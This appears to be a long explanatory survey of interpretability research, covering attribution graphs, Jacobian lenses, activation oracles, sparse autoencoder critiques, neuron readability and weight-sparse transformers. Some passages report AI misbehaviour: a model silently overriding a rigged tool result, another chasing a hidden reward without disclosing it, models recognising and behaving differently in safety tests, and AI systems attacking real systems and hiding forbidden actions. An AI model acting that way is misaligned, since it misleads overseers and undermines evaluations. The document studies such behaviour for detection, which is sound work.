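The graph holds the attention weights fixed at their actual values to keep the links simple. It can therefore show that a head copied information from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the first token. A head sets its weights by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token it might attend to. Both vectors are sums of features, so researchers can split each comparison into contributions from pairs of features. Anthropic added this step to its graphs in 2025.

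Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied a case in which the explanation depended on how the model computed its attention weights. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option multiple-choice questions. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Features for harm in the keys interacted with a refusal feature in the query and lowered attention to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. A graph with fixed attention weights would have shown that less information came from the correct option, but not why.

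### A calculator that gave the wrong answer

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an attribution graph from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

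The graph traces the final answer to two sources. Features for "ends in 91" became active while the model was still reading the question, so it had computed the answer before it called the tool. A feature for "ends in 92" became active at the tool's output. When the model wrote its answer, attention heads drew on both sources but more strongly on the earlier one, so the model answered 491.

This is a much better explanation than attributing the answer to the prompt's words, which would have highlighted the numbers in the problem and perhaps the tool's output. It still doesn't explain why the heads gave more weight to the earlier result, since the graph takes the attention weights as given. It also doesn't explain why the reply left out the discrepancy.

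### Lenses

Other methods translate activations into words without a learned dictionary. The simplest, the logit lens, takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the model's last step to it, skipping the remaining layers. This produces a list of likely next tokens, which is often meaningless in earlier layers because the same direction can represent different things at different depths.

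Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in July 2026, corrects for this. A Jacobian is a table of gradients that records how each number in one vector responds to a small change in each number of another. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers every token position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and a thousand prompts. Reading an activation h then takes one matrix multiplication before the usual last step, in which W_U turns a vector into a score for each token:

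lens(h) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ × h))

Averaging an activation's effects over many prompts separates what it generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one prompt. For example, if a prompt tells the model to answer "blue" when a film review is positive, a direction that represents approval raises the score of "blue". Averaged over a thousand ordinary prompts, the same direction should mostly raise the scores of words such as "good", which describe it better.

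When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed. Neither word was in the prompt or the reply.

Researchers checked the lens mainly by intervening on the model. When they suppressed the part of the activations that the lens reads, the model remained fluent but struggled with complex reasoning that it didn't write out. This is evidence that the model uses what the lens shows. A set of outside commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

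The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model. It also misses most of the features that a model represents, so a concept's absence from the list is weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented a refinement called the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. Some token positions have very noisy gradients, which distort the original lens's average. The new version groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad groups. It also replaces plain gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. They describe the results as preliminary.

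### Asking another model what an activation means

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert the activations into the oracle at placeholder tokens, then ask an ordinary question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions given to the model, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the activations. Training an oracle with eight billion parameters took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

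The researchers tested the oracle on models with planted secrets. In one test, each model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another, where the models followed hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method 52%. On three of four tasks, the oracle matched or beat every alternative, including methods that only query the model.

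*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, as anyone with the text could. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the oracle read the model's intermediate steps. The secret-word test is less open to this objection because the word appears nowhere in the text, but the oracle failed it about four times out of five.

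Oracles also need training questions with known answers, and for most activations nobody knows the answer. Natural language autoencoders, from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, avoid this. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text. A second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for a small reconstruction error:

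average of ‖h − reconstruction of h from the text‖²

This objective does not require the text to be readable, so the designers first train both models on summaries of ordinary passages, then add a penalty to keep the verbalizer from changing too much. They measure how well the activation is reconstructed by the share of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. The share is 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

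The two models could in principle have developed a private code. But paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Editing a description can test whether what it describes affects the model's output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. About half the time, the couplet then ended differently, most often with "mouse" or "house". But this edit might simply have made those words more likely.

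A second experiment avoids that problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. When the user asked for an odd number, the model nearly always gave an even one and did not mention the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit did not mention any number.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. One description claimed that a passage on Korean historical records cited a particular chronicle, which it didn't. Claims about a passage's general theme were more accurate than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more often true. The researchers could establish these patterns only for claims about the input text, because they have no record against which to check claims about what the model was computing.

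This matters most when the descriptions suggest that a model has recognised a safety test without mentioning it. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, more than 5% of transcripts showed such signs on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never mentioned being tested. That threshold is barely above the 4% rate in ordinary use. The rate also fell when researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic, which is better evidence of recognition.

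Outside evidence confirmed another result. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

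### The case against dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders have drawn heavier criticism than any other tool in this group. One objection is that their reconstructions of a model's activations are too inaccurate. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the real activations with reconstructed ones at a single layer usually makes the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers had obscured this by reporting errors on a linear scale, where a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 looks no worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Tracing a computation through many layers would need a reconstruction at each one, which could add further errors.

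The features also depend on the random weights that training starts from. Paulo and Belrose showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that two runs with different starting weights produce dictionaries of features that only partly overlap. If the method found the model's own units, the two dictionaries should largely match.

Korznikov and colleagues' *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) made a more damaging comparison, between fully trained autoencoders and versions in which parts that training would normally learn, such as the dictionary's directions, stayed at random values. The partly random versions scored about as well on common tests, including how easily people or models could label the features. This result also discredits the tests, since a score that random directions can match is poor evidence that training found meaningful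 features. Adebayo and colleagues had found the same weakness in saliency maps in 2018.

Sparse autoencoders also gave weak results on practical tasks. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on them. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the team expected classifiers built on a few readable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data than classifiers built on raw activations, but they mostly didn't. Using these features to remove specific knowledge from a model also worked poorly.

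In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of cases, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction that represented this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from the difference between two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it.

Defenders reply that a dictionary can be useful without being accurate or complete. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, argued this in reply to Bushnaq in 2024. He added that nobody knew how to measure the quality of a sparse autoencoder and that it is difficult to convert errors into lost computing power. Leo Gao, another researcher, accepted Bushnaq's measure but also wanted to measure how well people can explain when each feature activates.

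The strongest defence of sparse autoencoders is that they have led to unexpected discoveries. Nanda and colleagues credit them with revealing that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place, and with extracting a hidden goal that other researchers had planted. Such discoveries can be checked by other means, so random variation in the dictionary does less harm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found broad agreement between dictionary features and their written descriptions, though the features are usually vaguer. Anthropic was still extending the method in June 2026, when Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) presented a version in *Circuits Updates* that works on averages over whole turns of a conversation.

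On this evidence, dictionary features are a reasonable source of hypotheses about a model, but they have not been shown to be part of it. Cammarata goes further and argues that learning a dictionary was unnecessary because the model's own neurons are interpretable.

### Two laboratories change course

On 1 December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that the DeepMind team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team would instead work on problems directly relevant to the safety of advanced AI and judge its progress by tasks with measurable results, such as uncovering a goal planted in a model.

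The team thought the strongest argument for the change was that the new approach seemed likely to make a practical difference. They were also disappointed with the progress of the ambitious approach, including their own work on it. The error in dictionaries showed "no signs of going away". Models often compensate when researchers switch off a part, so it is hard to measure what that part does. Existing methods also struggled with what now mattered most, which was how large models use tools and reason at length. The team regretted spending months improving reconstruction scores without knowing how low the error had to be for the method to be useful. They now try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, and develop complex ones only when those fail. They did not rule out that full reverse-engineering could succeed with more time, but they called it one bet among several.

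Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with studies that describe models at other levels of detail.

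Lindsey's reasons have more to do with demand than with failure. AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. Lindsey also expects a model's written reasoning to reveal less of its thinking as models improve, which makes monitoring activations directly more urgent.

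## Which architectural choices make a network's neurons easier to read?

If people can read a model's neurons directly, they may not need to train a dictionary for it. How readable the neurons are depends partly on the architecture, including whether a layer's arithmetic applies to each number separately.

Suppose one layer of a lending network passes on two numbers, a for income and b for debt, and the next layer computes 2a − 4b. The network could instead store the sum s = a + b and the difference d = a − b, and the next layer could compute −s + 3d, which gives every applicant the same score. A researcher might call s uninterpretable because it rises with both income and debt, but there is no mathematical reason for the network to store a and b rather than s and d.

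An activation function that acts on each number separately removes this freedom. If a is 3 and b is −1, a ReLU turns them into 3 and 0. If the layer stores their sum and difference instead, 2 and 4, a ReLU leaves both unchanged, so the next layer can still recover b = −1. Because the two versions now compute different things, training can favor aligning single neurons with properties that are useful to switch on and off, which makes neurons the natural units of a layer.

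The residual stream of a transformer has no natural units. Layers read it through weights and write to it by addition, so someone could mix its numbers as in the example, adjust the weights on either side, and leave every output unchanged.

Natural units can still be hard to read. A ReLU network that has to multiply income by debt might use the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, because ReLUs can approximate squaring. Some of its neurons would then respond to high income and to high debt, even though the network has only two inputs and plenty of neurons.

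### Activation functions

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tried to get more readable neurons by making them compete. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, is:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

If two neurons have inputs of 4 and 1, the SoLU activation function outputs about 3.8 and 0.05, so the stronger neuron almost completely suppresses the weaker one. A property that the network spreads over many neurons loses most of its strength. In blind ratings, people understood more of the neurons in SoLU models than in ordinary ones.

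SoLU also made the models worse until the researchers added another normalization layer, which partly undid the competition between neurons. For example, if four neurons have inputs of 1 and four have inputs of 0, SoLU reduces the 1s to about 0.18, but normalization rescales the two groups to 1 and −1, which undoes the reduction. The researchers suspected that SoLU made some features easier to read while hiding others.

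Most current language models use a gated neuron called SwiGLU. It compares the incoming vector x with two learned vectors, a gate g and a value u, and multiplies the results:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU is a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. Its output is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones.

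| Gate, g · x | Value, u · x | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 |
| −4 | 3 | −0.2 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.8 |

The gate mostly determines whether the neuron is active, and the value determines the sign of its activation. An ordinary ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, but a gated neuron's can be positive or negative, and each sign can have its own meaning. The last row shows that a negative gate and a negative value can also produce a small positive activation.

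A neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector, w, to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats the neuron as a direction that the context switches on. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the Gospel writer. Its gate opens only when its value is negative, so it promotes "John" by adding a negative multiple of w. An automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

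Gates have a clear advantage for readability because a single neuron can come close to multiplying income by debt, without the sums and differences that ReLUs need. This works when the gate's input is large and positive, since SiLU then barely changes it. Gao and colleagues also list gates among the mechanisms that tend to make networks suppress redundant channels. But a reader has to understand three vectors for each gated neuron. The Qwen and Llama models in the studies below all have gated neurons, so those studies can't show whether gates made the neurons easier to read.

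A bilinear layer removes SiLU and multiplies the two numbers directly, (g · x) × (u · x). Each output of the layer is then a sum of products of pairs of inputs, which can be written from the weights as a table with one entry per pair. If the output is income times debt, only the entry for that pair is nonzero. No other common design lets people read a whole layer this exactly without running it on data. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues used bilinear layers in 2024 to interpret small networks from their weights.

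The drawback is that individual neurons are no longer natural units, because different sets of bilinear neurons can produce the same table. For example, one neuron can multiply income by debt, or one can square their sum while another squares their difference, and the table is identical. Designers who choose this layer would read the table instead of the neurons, but it has about 500,000 entries per output for 1,000 inputs.

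### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, make a more radical change. An ordinary network learns a weight for each connection and uses the same activation function in every neuron. A KAN learns a separate curve for each connection, and its neurons only add up the results. The name comes from a theorem that any continuous function of n inputs over a bounded range can take this form:

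f(x) = sum over q from 1 to 2n + 1 of Φ_q(sum over p from 1 to n of φ_qp(x_p))

Each φ and Φ in a KAN is a function of one number, so a person can look at its graph. For positive inputs, income times debt equals exp(ln income + ln debt), so a KAN can represent the product with two logarithmic curves and one exponential curve. Gao and colleagues report that designers can sometimes prune a trained KAN and turn what is left into a short formula.

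A KAN resembles the additive models that the lender could read, except that it also applies curves to the sums. This makes it more powerful but harder to read. Each input to an additive model has a name, such as debt, but the input to an outer curve is a sum of several other curves and may not mean anything to a person. The number of inner curves the formula needs also grows quickly, from 21 for three inputs to about two million for 1,000.

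Gao and colleagues summarise results from Hou and colleagues (2025), who found that KANs often need much more computation than ordinary networks, train less stably and perform worse as the model or the number of inputs grows. KANs therefore look more useful for finding a formula in a small scientific dataset than for building a readable language model.

### Retraining InceptionV1

The most direct evidence that ordinary architectural choices affect readability comes from InceptionV1, a 2014 image network that was the standard test case in early work on neurons. Researchers could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. In 2026, Cammarata, who helped establish that finding, retrained the network with modern improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

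Cammarata credits design changes meant to help deep layers learn, and argues that the original design caused its later layers to overflow. Two likely candidates are residual connections and batch normalization, which both became standard after InceptionV1. Longon (2025) points out in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* that InceptionV1 has no residual stream. Each of its layers must pass on everything later layers need, so its neurons may have to carry old information as well as compute something new.

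*Exploring normalization in deep residual networks with concatenated rectified linear units* found that a residual network with batch normalization learned at all depths, while one without it learned mostly in its later part. Learning mostly in the later part could also crowd the late layers, although the paper did not study readability. The 99–100% figure is for all of Cammarata's improvements together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

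*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press report on the essay, describes how the team judged the neurons. The usual tool, feature visualization, adjusts an image until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible, but the resulting images can be misleading. Because the training images include many cats and dogs, whiskers and fur appeared even in images for neurons that do not detect animals. The team constrained the procedure to stay close to the way real images activate the network, and also looked at what lowered each neuron's activation the most. They called a neuron readable if they could find a clear explanation for it.

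These methods changed the interpretation of the neuron that had seemed to respond to cat faces and car fronts. According to 高, the neuron detects V shapes, including the pointed faces of foxes and the spray from a fireboat, and round shapes suppress it.

Better tools explain part of the improvement, since 高 reports that they also made the original InceptionV1 much more readable. They can't explain all of it, because Cammarata still got messy deep layers when retraining the original architecture. But "a clear explanation" is a matter of judgement, and a researcher who expects a common theme can find one in many sets of pictures. Ratings from people who didn't know which network they were looking at, like those for SoLU, would be stronger evidence.

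*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found the opposite in AlexNet, an older network, where neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. This result is consistent with Cammarata's claim about old architectures, since AlexNet has neither residual connections nor batch normalization, and it also shows that neurons are not always the best units to read.

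### Width

Cammarata trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable, although narrower networks should be harder to read if networks overlap features because they lack neurons. The large versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car, while a single neuron in the small versions responded to many kinds.

高 describes a harsher test that cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The network had no residual stream, so information could not bypass the layer. All ten neurons were still readable but covered broader categories. One neuron responded to curves and loops, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles.

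This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't always produce arbitrary mixtures. But the toy models that motivated superposition predict overlap mainly for features that rarely occur together, and curves appear in nearly every photograph. Language models have many layers that must store thousands of rare facts, and those layers would be a better test.

Extra width may also give a person little more to read. Casper, Boix and colleagues argue in *Frivolous Units* that wide networks are "not really that wide" because they can develop compressible representations. If so, doubling a layer's neurons would not double the number of things it represents.

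### Neurons in language models

Earlier attempts to read the neurons of language models mostly failed. Cammarata recalls that when Anthropic scored the neurons of a one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron got 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. That year, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI could explain about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

Cammarata's figures for Qwen3-32B, a recent open-weight model, are very different. In preliminary audits, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata says these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. The same neuron also seemed to have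 unrelated jobs until researchers noticed that it often predicts the word "boat". The audit tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* explains why such percentages are hard to compare. A unit might count as having a single meaning because it responds to a coherent set of inputs, because a short description covers its behaviour, or because it has one causal role in the model. The "John" neuron fails the first test because it responds to inputs as different as password crackers and Gospels, but it passes the last because it has one causal role.

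Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed the essay with measurements on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced which earlier parts of the model activated each neuron and which later parts used its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that far outweighed the rest. Others were polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that had a rare second role involving tornadoes.

They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested it in three ways. A judge model used the descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which is much easier than telling apart two passages on related subjects. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description, they undid 73% of the recoverable damage. The agents could also write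 text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last test is the most persuasive, because a vague or mistaken description would rarely lead an agent to such extreme inputs. But it provides little evidence about weak activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence at activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and their descriptions are most accurate in those ranges.

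Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, studied what a neuron adds to the model's output. They read each neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts in different texts. The lens could also miss a second concept that no single token names.

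They also tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Without any training on labelled examples, neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Adding a neuron's output vector changed a model's behaviour about as effectively as trained methods did. Facts were harder to isolate. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represented related concepts.

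### How many neurons does a prediction use?

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A shared expert also processes every token. Gao and colleagues describe this architecture as more transparent because the router leaves a record of which experts handled a token. The record doesn't show what those experts computed.

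In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by 2.9%. A reader can therefore ignore most of these neurons for any one token with a modest rise in loss. But the neurons that matter change from token to token. Bushnaq's warning about dictionaries also applies here, because a small percentage rise in loss can be equivalent to a large reduction in training.

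The figure also excludes the shared expert, which the researchers left unchanged. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is included. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

The same group repeated the measurement on 23 open models. Of these, 17 are dense, meaning they have no router and use every neuron for every token. For each model, they found how many neurons they had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

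| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell as models grew in all four families, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. The number needed still rose, because the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. At one second per neuron, a person would take more than three days to read the 286,000 neurons behind a single token in the largest model.

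高 reports that Cammarata thinks better models are easier to interpret. That may be true of individual neurons, which this study didn't label. But for explaining a complete prediction, the number of neurons matters more than the share, and that number is getting worse.

The study also casts doubt on whether mixture-of-experts models have more readable neurons. Their expert neurons looked unusually selective, responding strongly to only a few kinds of token, but only when measured on the tokens the router sent them. In two models, the group replaced the router's sorting with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens first. The group hasn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. In Cammarata's audits, dense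 and mixture-of-experts models were roughly similar.

### Why one neuron responds to several things

The measurements above fit more than one account of how neurons acquire their meanings. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that neurons grow by "recursive generalization". One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the combination arbitrary. Under superposition, a network instead combines unrelated features because they don't interfere, so the features needn't be linked by such a chain.

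Cammarata says the pattern has held wherever the team looked. But people can find a plausible chain between almost any two ideas after the fact, which weakens this evidence. A better test would be to predict, before training continues, which offshoots a neuron will develop.

The essay also reinterprets the circuit that introduced superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata reports that the team traced the connections, switched parts off, and found that the neurons detect objects that face the camera and have matching sides. Their output feeds separate circuits for cars and dogs. Cammarata found nothing in the later layers that uses the combination to recover a hidden car feature, and knows of no other published circuit like it. If this analysis holds up, it removes an influential example of superposition, but it can't show that superposition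 is absent from other networks.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two, expecting models near full capacity to compress features in the residual stream but not in their neurons. Linsefors argues that the stream needs compression more, and that overlapping features everywhere would create too much interference, with errors that probably wouldn't be worth correcting. Linsefors also cites a method from the company Goodfire that splits a model's weights into active components and finds fewer of them than there are neurons. On this view, neurons could be readable even if the residual stream, which has no natural units, still needed a dictionary or a lens.

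Other researchers were less receptive. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, who also criticized the field's progress, said the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the essay.

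Cammarata kept the training data the same, so data can't explain the improvement in InceptionV1, though it might still matter more than architecture. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises a separate question about which texts the researchers used to test their explanations. People want explanations most when a model does something unexpected, so the post suggests testing explanations on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. An explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would, which the 95% accuracy against random text doesn't establish.

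Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells interpretability products and services. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest makes results from outside the company more valuable. Besides Shone and Dunlap's work, inneratom-ai credit the research group Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful.

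Neither result checks the estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main job. In November 2026, inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test it.

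## Does removing most of its connections make a language model understandable?

Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, a person explaining a prediction would still have to follow the connections between neurons. In an ordinary (dense) transformer with 2,048 numbers in its residual stream, each MLP neuron has 2,048 input weights and 2,048 output weights, almost all of them nonzero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small language models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

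Limiting the number of connections also gives the residual stream natural units, which it otherwise lacks. In the last section's example, a network could store either income and debt or their sum and difference, and produce the same outputs. But a neuron that uses only income needs one connection if income is stored separately and two if the sum and difference are stored. The limit therefore favors storing income and debt separately.

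### Training with few weights

The models follow the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, and were trained on Python code written by other language models. After each training step, the procedure keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix has the weights 0.8, −0.3, 0.05 and 0.02 and may keep two, the last two become zero. They still receive updates, so either can become nonzero again if its absolute value grows larger than that of one of the two that were kept.

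Training starts with all the weights and usually gets down to the final number of weights about halfway through. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains. The designers also allow only a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero. They add one dense table of how likely each token is to follow another, so that the few remaining weights don't have to store common pairs.

### Cutting out a circuit

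The team wrote 20 tasks in which a model must choose between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because that determines whether ".add" or "+=" should come next.

For each task, the team looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit's nodes are neurons, single numbers in an attention head's queries, keys or values, and points where a layer reads or writes one number of the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights that connect these nodes. A neuron that reads one number and writes one number therefore makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

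To delete a node, the team fixes its activation at its average over the training text, a technique called mean ablation. Each node has an adjustable number, called a mask, and the node stays only if its mask is above a cut-off. With the model's weights frozen, a second round of training adjusts the masks to minimise:

task loss + k × number of nodes kept

Here k sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. The cut-off, like a decision tree's thresholds, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the procedure uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

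The team measures readability by the number of edges left, averaged over the tasks. Each edge is a step that a person has to explain, so fewer edges mean less work. But a circuit with ten edges between meaningless nodes would also score well, so the team read some circuits by hand.

At the same overall prediction loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense one. Deleting only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task. The table shows how the main design choices affected the results.

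| Change | Model's prediction loss | Size of circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | Worse | Smaller |
| Larger model, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| More training text | Better | Generally larger |

The second row is the encouraging one because a larger model has more places to put each connection and fewer connections per neuron, so it can be both more capable and easier to understand.

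### Closing a quotation

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. It works as follows:

1. The string opens with a token that contains a single or double quotation mark.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to this token. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as a key and the second's as a value. The query at the end of the string is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark.
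4. The head copies the value to the end of the string. A positive value favours a double mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

For example, suppose the query is 2, and the key is 3 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The attention scores are 6 and 0, so softmax gives the opening mark about 98% of the attention. A double mark, with a value of 1, then contributes about 0.98 to the output, and a single mark, with a value of −1, contributes about −0.98.

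The team tested the claim that the query is constant by holding it fixed across all the training text. This raised the model's loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero, so treating the query as constant is a good but imperfect approximation.

The two neurons, the query-key pair and the value have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses only 9 of them. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. The circuit explains how the model closes strings in this task, but not everything its parts do.

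### Counting brackets

Another task asks whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. The model has to know whether the list is nested inside another, and it estimates this by averaging:

1. Each opening bracket activates a detector.
2. An attention head with a query close to zero gives every token about the same weight. Its output is therefore the detector's average over all the text so far.
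3. A second head uses this average as its query. It has an attention sink, a learned constant that absorbs the attention unless some token's score is high enough. Only a high average gets past it, and the head then favours two closing brackets.

Suppose the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the second head responds to averages above 0.15:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets predicted |
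|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray opening bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (wrong) |

The team predicted two errors from the circuit and then found both in the complete model, with nothing deleted. The model failed on long nested lists, and a misleading comment made it close a flat list with two brackets. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

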